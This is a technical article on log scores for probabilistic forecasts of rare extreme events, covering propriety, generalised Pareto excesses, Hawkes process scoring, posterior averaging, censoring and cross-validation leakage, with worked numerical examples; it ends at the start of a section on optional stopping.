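# Held-out log scores for probabilistic forecasts of rare extreme events, and their sequential evaluation in time

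## Log scores, extreme events and posterior samples: the background

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of something not yet observed. It might give a 1% chance of a large earthquake in a region next week, or a probability curve for the size of the next big market loss. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the actual outcome into one number, so that people can compare the records of forecasters or models. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is awkward to use for earthquakes, market crashes and mass-casualty attacks, because most of the record is periods without an event and a handful of events carry much of the information.

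The log score goes back to a lecture that the statistician I. J. Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published in 1952. In that paper, reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, Good wanted a method "for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates" and noted a link with information theory. A higher score is better, but many recent papers, including the review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the sign so that a lower score is better. This does not change the rankings. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a lead of 1 nat means that one forecast gave the outcome about 2.72 times the probability that the other did.

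### Propriety, and what a wrong probability costs

Take a single yes-or-no event to which a forecast gives probability $p$. The log score is $\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$E(p) = q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

and its slope in $p$ is $(q-p)/[p(1-p)]$. The slope is positive while $p$ lies below $q$ and negative above it, so the expected score peaks at $p=q$ and nowhere else. That proves the log score strictly proper in the binary case. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

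Rules without this property can reward forecasters for misreporting the probability of rare events. Suppose a rule gives a score of $p$ if the event happens and $1-p$ if it does not, where $p$ is the reported probability. The expected score is linear in $p$, so the best report for any event less likely than not is zero. A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance would therefore do best to report zero. A subtler example is the parimutuel gambling score, which an international programme for testing earthquake forecasts had used to rank models. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that this score is improper in general. The direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts take part.

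Subtracting $E(p)$ from $E(q)$ gives the average loss from reporting $p$ when the truth is $q$:

$$E(q)-E(p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. For a true density $q(y)$ and a forecast density $p(y)$, it is $\int q(y)\ln[q(y)/p(y)]\,dy$. It cannot be negative, because $\ln x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$. Setting $x=p/q$ and averaging over $q$ gives the result, with equality only when the two distributions agree. So the log score is strictly proper for densities too. When two forecasts are both wrong, as they always are in practice, the difference between their expected scores equals the difference between their divergences.

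When events are rare, a single event can dominate a comparison of log scores. Suppose one forecast puts the weekly chance of an event at 1% and another puts it at 2%. If the event happens, the 2% forecast gains $\ln(0.02/0.01)=0.693$ nats relative to the other. In a week without an event, the 1% forecast gains $\ln(0.99/0.98)=0.010$ nats, so one event outweighs about 68 quiet weeks. If the 1% forecast is exactly right, its lead grows by an average of 0.003 nats a week, or 0.3 nats over 100 weeks, which is less than half the effect of a single event. The 2% forecast will nevertheless have the higher total score after 100 weeks if two or more events occur, and the chance of that is about 26%.

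The log score depends on ratios of probabilities. The Brier score, another strictly proper score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (coded 1 or 0), so it depends on absolute differences. As a result, the two can rank forecasts of rare events differently. Serafini and colleagues point out that, under the Brier score, always forecasting zero does better on average than any forecast above twice the true probability. Under the log score, a forecast of zero scores minus infinity the first time the event occurs. That seems the right penalty for ruling out a disaster that then happens, though it also means that one forecast can reduce the total score of a long and otherwise good record to minus infinity.

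These averages mean little when they are computed on outcomes that the forecaster has already used. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016) explain in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* that the log score on the data used to fit a model overestimates how well the model will score on new data, because fitting also adjusts the parameters to noise. Analysts therefore hold out part of the record, fit the model to the rest (the training data) and score it only on the held-out part. For events in time, the natural choice is a test window that follows the training period. Earthquake forecasting uses the strictest form of this test. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) describe in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* how testing centres use only data recorded after the modellers have submitted their models.

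### Densities and locality

For a continuous quantity, any exact value has probability zero, so the log score uses the density $p(y)$ instead. The probability of landing in a narrow interval of width $\delta$ around $y$ is about $p(y)\,\delta$, so the difference $\ln p_1(y)-\ln p_2(y)$ is still the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives this direct interpretation as one reason to include the log score in every evaluation.

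The score is also local: it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome that occurred, and the shape of the curve elsewhere does not enter. Among smooth proper rules this property singles out the log score. Bernardo proved in 1979, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recount, that every proper rule of this kind is a positive multiple of the log score plus a term that depends on the outcome alone. A version of the argument for three or more possible outcomes fits in a few lines. Let a local rule pay $s(p_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs. For the expected payment $\sum_i q_i s(p_i)$ to peak at $p=q$, with the probabilities adding to one, $q_i s'(q_i)$ must take the same value for every $i$. This can hold for all possible $q$ only if $x\,s'(x)$ is a constant, and then $s(x)=a\ln x+b$. With just two outcomes the argument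 fails, since $p$ fixes $1-p$, which is why the Brier score can compete on yes-or-no events. (Some authors, such as Ehm and Gneiting (2011), use "local" more widely, for rules that may also depend on how the density behaves immediately around the outcome.)

Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. Atmospheric scientists have often preferred the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the cumulative forecast curve with a step at the observed value and is meant to give credit for near misses. Du's counterexample is a forecast with two humps and a gap between them. This forecast gets its best possible CRPS when the outcome lands at its median, in the middle of the gap, where it assigned no probability.

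The ranking of two forecasts can depend on the scoring rule. In another of Du's examples, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the two forecasts are normal with the correct mean but standard deviations of 2 and 1/2. The log score favours the wider forecast by 0.49 nats per outcome on average, while the CRPS favours the narrower one. For extremes, where false confidence is the more serious error, the log score's ranking seems better here. However, locality is a drawback in the tails, because the forecast density beyond the largest observed event never enters the log score directly.

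### Exceedances, marks and events that cluster

Extreme-value statistics usually begins by fixing a high threshold $u$ and keeping only the observations above it, the exceedances. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, do this for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1951 to 2020, treating the worst 5% of days as extreme. The excess $y$ is the amount by which an observation passes the threshold, and the standard model for it is the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD). Its cumulative probability is

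$$G(y) = 1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

with a scale $\sigma>0$ and a shape $\xi$. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes the exponential $1-e^{-y/\sigma}$. A positive shape gives a heavy tail that falls off as a power of $y$, and a negative one gives a largest possible excess. The justification is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem: for independent draws from one distribution, under regularity conditions, the distribution of the excess approaches a GPD as the threshold rises. At any threshold an analyst can actually use, the GPD is an approximation.

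The log score of a single excess follows by differentiating $G$ and taking logarithms:

$$\ln g(y) = -\ln\sigma-\left(1+\frac{1}{\xi}\right)\ln\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, an exponential forecast and a generalized Pareto forecast with $\xi=0.5$ score −1.00 and −1.22 at an excess of 1, so the exponential leads by 0.22 nats. At an excess of 10 they score −10.0 and −5.4, so the exponential trails by 4.6 nats. One excess of 10 therefore cancels the exponential's lead from about 21 excesses of 1, much as one event cancelled the gains from 68 quiet weeks in the binary case.

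Extremes also have times. The size attached to a timed event is its mark: the excess of a loss, the magnitude of an earthquake, the death toll of an attack. In the simplest model exceedances arrive at a constant rate, independently of one another. Real ones often come in bursts, with long quiet spells between, and the share-index losses that Ross and Markwick plot are also larger in some periods than in others. A forecast that can follow such behaviour needs a rate that depends on the past. The conditional intensity $\lambda(t\mid H_t)$ is the expected rate of events at time $t$ given the history $H_t$ of everything before $t$. For a very short interval of length $\Delta$, the probability of an event is about $\lambda(t\mid H_t)\,\Delta$. The rate of events of size $y$ at time $t$ is then the density $f$ of the mark times the rate of events of any size:

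$$\lambda(t,y\mid H_t)=f(y\mid t,H_t)\;\lambda(t\mid H_t).$$

Ross and Markwick build $f$ from GPDs whose scale can differ between clusters of events. Turning these factors into the likelihood of a whole event sequence takes a further derivation, because the periods without events also contribute to it.

The Hawkes process is the standard model of clustering. Each event raises the rate of further events for a while:

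$$\lambda(t\mid H_t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\kappa\,h(t-t_i).$$

Here $\mu$ is a background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of earlier events, and $h$ is a density that spreads the extra rate over the time after each event. Since $h$ integrates to 1, $\kappa$ is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. With a background of 0.1 events a day, $\kappa=0.5$ and $h(s)=e^{-s}$ with $s$ in days, the rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 just after an isolated event and falls to about 0.125 three days later. The process can also be described as a family tree, in which background events occur without being triggered by earlier ones, and every event, background or triggered, may have "children" that have children in turn.

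### Posterior draws and the predictive density

The parameters of such a model are unknown, and with few events a wide range of values is plausible, especially for the shape $\xi$. A Bayesian analysis describes this uncertainty by combining a prior distribution over the parameters, written together as $\theta$, with the training data $D$ to give the posterior distribution $p(\theta\mid D)$. The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so software samples from it instead, typically by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. The output is a list of thousands of posterior draws. Each draw is a complete set of parameter values, for instance one value each for $\mu$, $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$, and therefore a complete version of the model. A parameter that the data determine precisely varies little from draw to draw.

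A held-out score needs one forecast, not thousands. The predictive density supplies it by averaging over the posterior:

$$p(\tilde y\mid D)=\int p(\tilde y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(\tilde y\mid\theta^{s}),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the new outcome and $\theta^{1},\dots,\theta^{S}$ are the draws. The log score is the logarithm of this average. Taking the logarithm first and averaging afterwards gives a different and lower number whenever the draws disagree. Suppose that half the draws have $\xi=0$ and half $\xi=0.5$, with $\sigma=1$ throughout, and that the new excess is 10. The predictive density scores −6.06. The average of the separate log scores is −7.69, and a forecast that simply plugs in the mean shape of 0.25 scores −6.26. The heavy-tailed draws dominate the average out there, which is how uncertainty about the shape ends up as a thicker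 predictive tail.

### Units and thresholds

A probability has no units, but a density is a probability per unit of something. If a forecaster re-expresses a quantity $y$ as $x=\phi(y)$, the density changes by a Jacobian factor,

$$p_X(x)=p_Y(y)\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|,$$

and the log score shifts by the logarithm of that factor. Recording losses in dollars instead of thousands of dollars lowers the score of every event by $\ln 1000=6.9$ nats, though the forecast is the same. A log score quoted alone for a continuous quantity, whether −3 or +12, therefore carries no information about quality.

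The difference between two forecasts' log scores does not change when the outcome variable is transformed. The Jacobian factor depends on the outcome and the transformation but not on the forecast, so it appears in both scores and cancels. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) likewise notes that likelihood values depend on the choice of data variable but likelihood ratios do not. Du proves the cancellation for any smooth one-to-one change of variable and shows that the CRPS lacks this property. In Du's example, cubing wind speed to get wind power can reverse the CRPS ranking of two forecasts, although neither forecast has changed.

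The cancellation requires both densities to refer to the same scale. A model fitted to the logarithm of losses gives a density per unit of log loss, and dividing by the loss $y$ turns it into a density per dollar. An analyst who forgets the division gives the model an extra $\ln y$ nats per event, which is 13.8 for a loss of a million dollars and would hide any real difference in skill. When the marks are whole numbers, such as death tolls, a forecaster can score arbitrarily high by using a continuous density with a very thin, very tall spike at each whole number. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Scoring the probability of each count instead of a density removes the problem.

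Thresholds need the same care, because they change which events are scored. Suppose that the excesses over $u$ follow an exponential distribution with scale 1 and that the forecast is exactly right. Its expected log score is −1 per event, or about −100 for 100 exceedances. If we raise the threshold by 1, about 37 events remain, their excesses follow the same exponential distribution, and the total is about −37. The total rises by about 63 nats only because 63 fewer events are scored. Averaging per event does not remove the dependence on the threshold in general, since for a heavy-tailed GPD the scale grows with the threshold and the average score falls.

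Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only on "exactly the same set of situations". If one model is fitted above a threshold $u$ and another above a higher threshold $v$, the analyst can compare them by converting the first to threshold $v$. Under a GPD, the excesses over $v$ follow another GPD with the same shape and with scale $\sigma+\xi(v-u)$, and the model's event rate is multiplied by $1-G(v-u)$. For a model averaged over posterior draws, the analyst converts each draw separately. Both models are then scored on the same events above $v$ in the same test window, but this leaves out the exceedances between $u$ and $v$, which may be most of the data.

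## Mathematical derivation: scoring timed events one after another

The event times in a test window of a clustered process depend on one another, so together with the event-free intervals between them they form a single outcome. The log score of that outcome requires the joint density of the whole list of times. The chain rule of probability writes a joint probability as a product of conditional ones, $P(A,B,C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)$, and the conditional intensity provides the factors.

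### From short slices to the whole window

Cut a window from time 0 to time $T$ into slices of length $\Delta$, so short that none holds more than one event. Given the history, a slice at time $t$ contains an event with probability of about $\lambda(t\mid H_t)\,\Delta$ and stays empty with probability of about $1-\lambda(t\mid H_t)\,\Delta$. Multiply these probabilities over all the slices and take the logarithm. A slice with an event at $t_i$ contributes $\ln\lambda(t_i\mid H_{t_i})+\ln\Delta$. An empty slice contributes $\ln(1-\lambda\Delta)\approx-\lambda\Delta$, and as the slices shrink these small terms add up to an integral. With $n$ events, the total is

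$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\lambda(t_i\mid H_{t_i})-\int_0^T\lambda(t\mid H_t)\,dt+n\ln\Delta.$$

The last term depends on the width of the slices and the number of events but not on the forecast, so it cancels from every score difference. Dropping it turns the probability into a density and leaves the point-process log score:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\lambda(t_i\mid H_{t_i})-\int_0^T\lambda(t\mid H_t)\,dt.$$

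Brehmer and colleagues prove that the sliced score converges to the continuous one after a correction for slice width. In their simulations of 500 Hawkes sequences over 50 time units, the score differences with 1,000 slices already closely resembled those from the continuous formula.

The integral is the score of the silences. Let $R(t)$ be the probability that no event has occurred by time $t$ since the last one at time $s$. In each further slice a fraction $\lambda\Delta$ of this probability is lost, so $R$ falls at the rate $\lambda R$, which gives

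$$R(t)=\exp\left(-\int_s^t\lambda(u\mid H_u)\,du\right).$$

The density of the next event at $t$ is therefore $\lambda(t\mid H_t)\,R(t)$, the intensity at $t$ times the probability of no event between the previous event and $t$. Multiplying these densities for all $n$ events by the probability of no event from $t_n$ to $T$ gives $e^{\ell}$ again. So the integral has to run to the end of the window, not just to the last event. Without the integral, a forecaster could multiply every intensity by ten and gain 2.30 nats per event without any penalty. A window with no events still has a score. Over ten days, it is −2 for a constant rate of 0.2 a day and −1 for a rate of 0.1 a day.

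Since the rate of marked events factors into $\lambda$ and the mark density $f$, marks simply add one more sum:

$$\ell_{\text{marked}}=\ell+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln f(y_i\mid t_i,H_{t_i}),$$

where the history now includes the earlier marks as well as the earlier times. The marks need no integral of their own, because $f$ already integrates to 1 over all sizes. Analysts do well to report the timing score and the mark score separately, since a single extreme mark can be worth several nats and hide everything that the forecasts got right or wrong about timing.

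### Two events in ten days

This example uses the earlier Hawkes process, with $\mu=0.1$ a day, $\kappa=0.5$ and $h(s)=e^{-s}$. The test window lasts ten days, with no earlier history, and events occur at days 4.0 and 4.2. The rival forecast is a Poisson process with a constant rate of 0.2 a day. This is also the long-run rate of the Hawkes process, because each background event leads to an average of $1/(1-\kappa)=2$ events, including itself.

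The Hawkes intensity is 0.1 until day 4.0. By day 4.2 the event at day 4.0 has raised it to $0.1+0.5e^{-0.2}=0.509$. Its integral over the window is

$$0.1\times10+0.5\,(1-e^{-6})+0.5\,(1-e^{-5.8})=1.997,$$

so the Hawkes score is $\ln0.1+\ln0.509-1.997=-4.97$. The Poisson score is $2\ln0.2-2=-5.22$. The Hawkes forecast leads by 0.24 nats, made up as follows.

| Part of the window | Hawkes | Poisson | Hawkes lead |
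|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, day 0 to 4.0 | −0.40 | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Event at day 4.0 | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.69 |
| Silence, day 4.0 to 4.2 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Event at day 4.2 | −0.67 | −1.61 | +0.93 |
| Silence, day 4.2 to 10 | −1.49 | −1.16 | −0.33 |
| Total | −4.97 | −5.22 | +0.24 |

The Hawkes forecast scored worse on the unexpected event at day 4.0 but more than made up for it on the next event. It then lost some of its lead because it had assigned a higher probability to further events, which did not occur. Leaving out the quiet period after day 4.2 would more than double its final lead, to 0.57 nats.

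This ranking depends on adding each test event to the history once it has happened. If an analyst leaves both events out, in the mistaken belief that a forecast must never use held-out data, the Hawkes intensity stays at 0.1 throughout. The score is then $2\ln0.1-1=-5.61$, which is 0.39 nats below the Poisson forecast's score. This is the score of a Poisson process with rate 0.1, not of the Hawkes forecast. Leaving out only the event at day 4.0 lowers the score further, to −6.10, because the intensity no longer rises before the event at day 4.2 but still rises after it, which increases the penalty for the quiet period that follows.

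### Why the sequential score is strictly proper

Let $\lambda$ be the true conditional intensity and $g$ the one that a forecaster reports. Both may depend on the history in any way. Given the history, an event falls in the next slice with probability $\lambda\Delta$, so the expected sum of $\ln(\lambda/g)$ over the events equals the expected integral of $\lambda\ln(\lambda/g)$ over time. The expected score difference is therefore

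$$E[\ell_\lambda-\ell_g]=E\int_0^T\left[\lambda\ln\frac{\lambda}{g}-\lambda+g\right]dt.$$

Writing $x=g/\lambda$ turns the bracket into $\lambda\,(x-1-\ln x)$. Since $\ln x\le x-1$, this is never negative, and it is zero only when $x=1$. So the true intensity has the best expected score, and another forecast can match that score only if it equals the true intensity at almost every moment of almost every possible history. (This assumes that the expected scores are finite.) For example, reporting a rate of 0.2 a day when the true rate is 0.1 worsens the expected score by 0.031 nats a day.

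Brehmer, Gneiting, Schlather and Strokorb obtained the result in their 2021 paper by a stepwise argument. The forecaster gives a density for the time of each event conditional on all earlier events, and a scoring rule for densities evaluates it. After the last event, a scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes evaluates the forecast probability that the rest of the window stays empty. The total score is the sum of these scores, which equals $\ell$ if they are all log scores. Brehmer and colleagues state that the total is strictly proper for the conditional intensity on the window if every component is strictly proper. Their proof uses the tower property, by which the overall expectation of a step's score is the average, over all histories, of its expectation given the history. Since reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score after each history, it also gives the best expected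 score overall.

The direct proof confirms the result for log scores, but the general statement, which lets the analyst combine any strictly proper components, is too broad. Suppose that the chance of an event in the window is 0.5, and that the score up to the first event is the log score for the event time or, if the window is empty, twice the log score for an empty window. Each rule is strictly proper by itself. If the forecaster reports a chance $b$ of an event, the part of the expected score that depends on $b$ is $0.5\ln b+2\times0.5\ln(1-b)$, which peaks at $b=1/3$ instead of the honest report of 0.5. This happens because the yes-or-no score enters only when no event occurs, so doubling it gives that outcome too much weight. Each step needs a single proper score that covers both possibilities, an event at some time before $T$ or no event by $T$.

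### The silence after the last event as a censored waiting time

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, has long dealt with such outcomes. When the window closes, the analyst knows only that the next event will come after $T$, and statisticians call this waiting time right-censored. Two papers from 2026 give a general way to score forecasts of such times.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, treat the case where everyone stops observing at a common time $\tau$. Their rule is to censor the forecast in the same way as the data, by moving all its probability beyond $\tau$ into one outcome, "not yet", and then to apply a strictly proper score. For a forecast with density $f$ and cumulative probability $F$, the log score becomes

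$$\ln f(t)\ \text{ if the event comes at } t<\tau,\qquad \ln[1-F(\tau)]\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

$\ell$ scores each step in this way. Given the history up to an event, the time left in the window is fixed, so the fixed-horizon result applies to the next waiting time. The tower property then combines the steps. This also repairs the general theorem, provided that each step uses one proper score for the whole censored outcome.

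A simulation by Taggart and colleagues shows that scoring only the events that happened can favor a wrong forecast. They generated 10,000 failure times, each the sum of three random parts. One forecaster knew two of the parts and the correct distribution of the third. A second, pessimistic forecaster had the same information but made the third part too short. After four months, about 21% of the failures had occurred. When only those were scored with the CRPS, where lower is better, the pessimistic forecaster averaged 0.237 and the correct one 0.315. The pessimistic forecaster gained by predicting early failures, since the late ones were not counted. With the censored log score at six months, the correct forecaster did better, scoring −0.546 against −0.711. An analyst who scores event times but leaves out the event-free period at the end of each window makes the same mistake. The effect is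 smaller because each window has only one such period, but when a window has only two or three events, that period is a large part of the record.

Some records end at an unpredictable time, for instance when an instrument fails. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the method to such records by averaging the censored score over the stopping times compatible with what was observed. For most scores this requires the distribution of the stopping times, which the CRPS, for example, uses to weight the period after an observed event. The log score doesn't require this distribution and keeps the same two-part form. The paper's propriety result assumes that the stopping time is independent of the event time given the known covariates. This assumption would fail if large earthquakes tended to destroy the instrument.

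Censoring also limits strict propriety, because two forecasts that agree until the window closes receive the same score, however much they differ afterward. In the two-event example, a kernel that matched $e^{-s}$ for six days and then had a second peak at day 30 would receive the same score as the original, if both had the same intensity inside the window.

### Dividing by the number of events

Totals from windows of different lengths are hard to compare. In their simulations, Brehmer and colleagues divide each total by the length of the window, which preserves propriety because the length is fixed in advance. They warn against dividing by the number of events. That number is random and is part of what is being forecast, so dividing by it interferes with propriety.

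A Poisson process shows the size of the problem. A forecast with constant rate $r$ has the total score $n\ln r-rT$ and hence the per-event score $\ln r-rT/n$. Windows without events have no per-event score, so suppose that the analyst skips them. The expected per-event score is then $\ln r-rT\,E[1/n\mid n\ge1]$, and it peaks at

$$r=\frac{1}{T\,E[1/n\mid n\ge1]}.$$

If the true rate is 0.2 a day and the windows last ten days, the expected value of $1/n$ is 0.577 and the report with the best expected per-event score is 0.173. Even a forecast of 0.15, a quarter too low, scores slightly better than the true rate on this measure, although the total score favours the true rate by an average of 0.075 nats per window. The bias arises because a per-event average gives quiet windows the same weight as busy ones. With a true forecast, the integrated intensity subtracts 2 nats from the total score in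 every window. That is 2 nats per event in a window with one event but only 0.4 in a window with five, so lowering the rate helps most where events are few. The bias is therefore most harmful for rare extremes and shrinks as the counts grow. With 50 events expected per window, the best report is only about 2% too low.

The warning applies directly to "information gain per event", a figure common in earthquake forecasting. Information gain is a model's log score minus that of a reference, usually a Poisson process with a constant rate. In the original version, which David Vere-Jones proposed in 1998, the divisor is time. As Brehmer and colleagues recount, the expected gain per unit time of a stationary process (one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time) has an upper limit,

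$$E[\lambda\ln\lambda]-\bar\lambda\ln\bar\lambda,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the mean intensity. The formula for $E[\ell_\lambda-\ell_g]$ yields this limit at once when $g$ is the constant $\bar\lambda$. It measures how predictable the process is: a constant intensity gives zero, and the limit rises as the intensity swings more widely.

In the two-event example, the information gain is 0.24 nats in total, 0.024 per day or 0.12 per event. Within one window, dividing both forecasts' total scores by the same $n$ cannot change which forecast leads. But averaging per-event figures over many windows or regions, or tuning a model to maximise them, can cause problems. A safer per-event figure is the sum of the score differences over all windows divided by the total number of events. It always has the same sign as the total score difference, which should be reported beside it.

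### Events that raise the intensity and events that revise the parameters

An event in the test window can affect later forecasts in two ways. For fixed values of $\mu$, $\kappa$ and the kernel, the event at day 4.0 raises the intensity at day 4.2. The event is also evidence about $\mu$ and $\kappa$, so it can change their posterior. The sequential score must include the first effect. Whether it includes the second depends on how the analyst averages over the posterior.

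Let $x_i$ stand for step $i$: the silence since the previous event and then event $i$, with its mark if it has one. A final step holds the silence up to $T$. Write $x_{<i}$ for the steps before $i$ and $D$ for the training data. A one-step forecast with an updated posterior has the density

$$q_i=\int p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D,x_{<i})\,d\theta.$$

(The training history also enters the intensity, but the notation leaves it out.) Bayes' rule for the update after step $i$ says that

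$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D,x_{<i})=q_i\,p(\theta\mid D,x_{<i},x_i).$$

Start from the training posterior and apply this identity at every step in turn. The result is

$$p(\theta\mid D)\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\theta)=p(\theta\mid D,x_{\text{all}})\prod_i q_i.$$

Now integrate both sides over $\theta$. The final posterior on the right integrates to 1, which leaves

$$\int\Big[\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\theta)\Big]p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta=\prod_i q_i.$$

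The left side is the likelihood of the whole window averaged over the training posterior, and the right side is a product of one-step forecasts whose posterior is updated after every event. Averaging whole-window likelihoods over the training draws, as in the formula of Ross and Markwick, therefore gives the score of a forecaster who updates after every event, without any refitting. The average includes this updating because draws that give the early test events a high density get more weight in the forecasts of later events.

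Averaging each step separately gives a different score,

$$\sum_i\ln\int p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,$$

in which every step uses the same training posterior. The intensity still responds to past events, but the posterior stays frozen.

The two-event example can show the difference. Suppose that the posterior consists of two equally likely draws, the Hawkes process above and the Poisson process of rate 0.2 (a Hawkes process with $\mu=0.2$ and $\kappa=0$). Averaging the whole-window likelihoods gives

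$$\ln\left(\tfrac12e^{-4.974}+\tfrac12e^{-5.219}\right)=-5.09.$$

The updated forecasts score −2.55, −1.19 and −1.36 on the three steps, which add up to the same −5.09. The weight of the Hawkes draw falls from 0.50 to 0.43 after the event at day 4.0, because the Poisson draw gave that event a higher density, and rises to 0.64 after the event at day 4.2. With the weights frozen at one half, the steps score −2.55, −1.13 and −1.31, or −4.98 in total. The frozen forecast does better here because both times the updated weights favoured the draw that scored worse on the next step. With other data the order could reverse.

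Both numbers are valid log scores, but for different forecasts. The frozen score suits an agency that will not re-estimate its model during the window, and the whole-window score suits one that will. If one model is given a frozen score and another a whole-window score, the comparison reflects the difference in procedure as well as the difference in models. The two scores tend to differ most when the training data are few and the posterior is wide. The frozen score also depends on where the steps begin and end. Cutting the same window into infinitesimal steps, which amounts to averaging the intensity itself, gives −4.93. The whole-window score is the same however the window is cut, apart from Monte Carlo error.

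The intensity at an event and the probability of the preceding silence belong to the same draw, so the analyst has to multiply them within each draw before averaging over the draws. Averaging them separately and then multiplying the averages is wrong. For two equally likely constant rates of 0.1 and 0.4, it gives a waiting-time "density" of $0.25\times\tfrac12(e^{-0.1t}+e^{-0.4t})$, whose integral over all $t$ is 1.56 instead of 1. The excess inflates the score, here by $\ln1.56=0.45$ nats per event.

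### How leave-one-out validation leaks the future

Analysts with little data often prefer cross-validation to a single test window. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to all observations but one, scores the one left out, and repeats this for every observation. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, explain that this overestimates how well a model predicts the future from the past, because observations made after time $t$ help to predict the one at time $t$.

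With clustered events, the leak goes beyond the parameters. Remove the event at day 4.0 from the example, keep the one at day 4.2, and hold the Hawkes parameters at their known values. Given the rest of the window, the rate that the model implies for an event at day 4.0 is the density of the window with both events divided by its density with only the later one:

$$\frac{e^{-4.974}}{e^{-3.801}}=0.31\text{ a day}.$$

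A forecaster on day 4.0 had only the background rate of 0.1. Knowing about the event at day 4.2 roughly triples that rate, because the later event is easier to explain if an earlier one triggered it. This adds 1.13 nats that no real forecast could have gained. A Poisson process with known parameters gains nothing from knowing later events, so leave-one-out validation can also favour models with clustering.

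Removing a single event while ignoring the region around it discards only part of the data, because the absence of events is information too. Montcho, Rue and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process*, for spatial events whose intensity is itself a random surface. They therefore hold out whole regions, including the empty space. The counterpart in time is to hold out a whole interval, including the periods without events. If the interval is in the middle of the record, later events would still leak information, so for forecasting the fit has to exclude everything after the interval starts.

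This leads to leave-future-out validation. Bürkner and colleagues fit the model to a minimum number of initial observations, score its forecast of what comes next, add that data to the training set and repeat. Every forecast therefore uses a posterior based only on the past. The exact method requires refitting the model at each step, so they also developed an approximation.

### Forecasts issued once for the whole window

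Sequential scores evaluate forecasts that are updated after each event, but many practical forecasts must stay fixed for a week or a year. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), for example, considers earthquake forecasts for Italy that cover seven-day periods. How well a model reacts to the latest event is weak evidence of how well it predicts a week's total at the start of the week.

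By the chain rule, $\ell$ is also the log score of a complete probability distribution over event sequences, issued on day 0. That distribution specifies how to update the forecast after every possible history, such as raising the intensity to 0.6 if an event comes at day 4.0. The sequential score depends partly on how good these updates are. Somebody who must set aside emergency supplies on day 0 cannot use them, and needs the distribution of the number of events over the ten days.

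On that question, the ranking in the two-event example reverses. The Poisson forecast gives exactly two events in ten days a probability of 0.271. Integrating the Hawkes density over all pairs of event times gives 0.143, because the Hawkes process puts more probability on empty windows and large bursts. The log scores for the count are −1.31 and −1.95, so the Poisson forecast leads by 0.64 nats, although it trails by 0.24 on the full sequence. The Hawkes forecast gained its largest advantage at day 4.2, by using an event that was still four days away when the window opened. The reversal shows that the two scores measure different things, but one window cannot show which forecast is better in general.

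To test a forecast at its real horizon, the analyst has to score the quantity it covers, using only information from before the issue date. For observations at regular intervals, Bürkner and colleagues do this with the joint density of the next $M$ observations given the data up to the present. For a count, the analyst averages the probability of the observed count over the posterior at the issue date. If a forecast gives only an expected count $m$, the analyst can use $N\ln m-m$, the Poisson log score of the observed count $N$ without its constant term. This score is strictly proper for the expectation even when the events cluster, and Brehmer and colleagues apply this result to the expected numbers of earthquakes in map cells. The two forecasts in the example have expected counts of 1.80 and 2, and they almost tie on this score because it depends only on the mean, not on how the probability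 is spread around it. The Poisson forecast leads by 0.01 nats.

Sometimes a spatial model is easy to simulate but the density of a whole pattern is intractable. For such forecasts, *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) introduces proper scores based on summary statistics, such as a measure of clustering. The analyst computes the statistic for simulated patterns and compares the results with its value for the observed pattern. These scores test only the features that the chosen statistics capture, so a forecast can score well on the clustering of events and still be wrong about their number.

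## Mathematical guarantees for a score watched as events arrive

A test period for rare events can last for years, and few analysts wait until it ends to look at the score. They check after each new event and may stop once one forecast's lead looks convincing. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and ordinary significance tests do not account for it.

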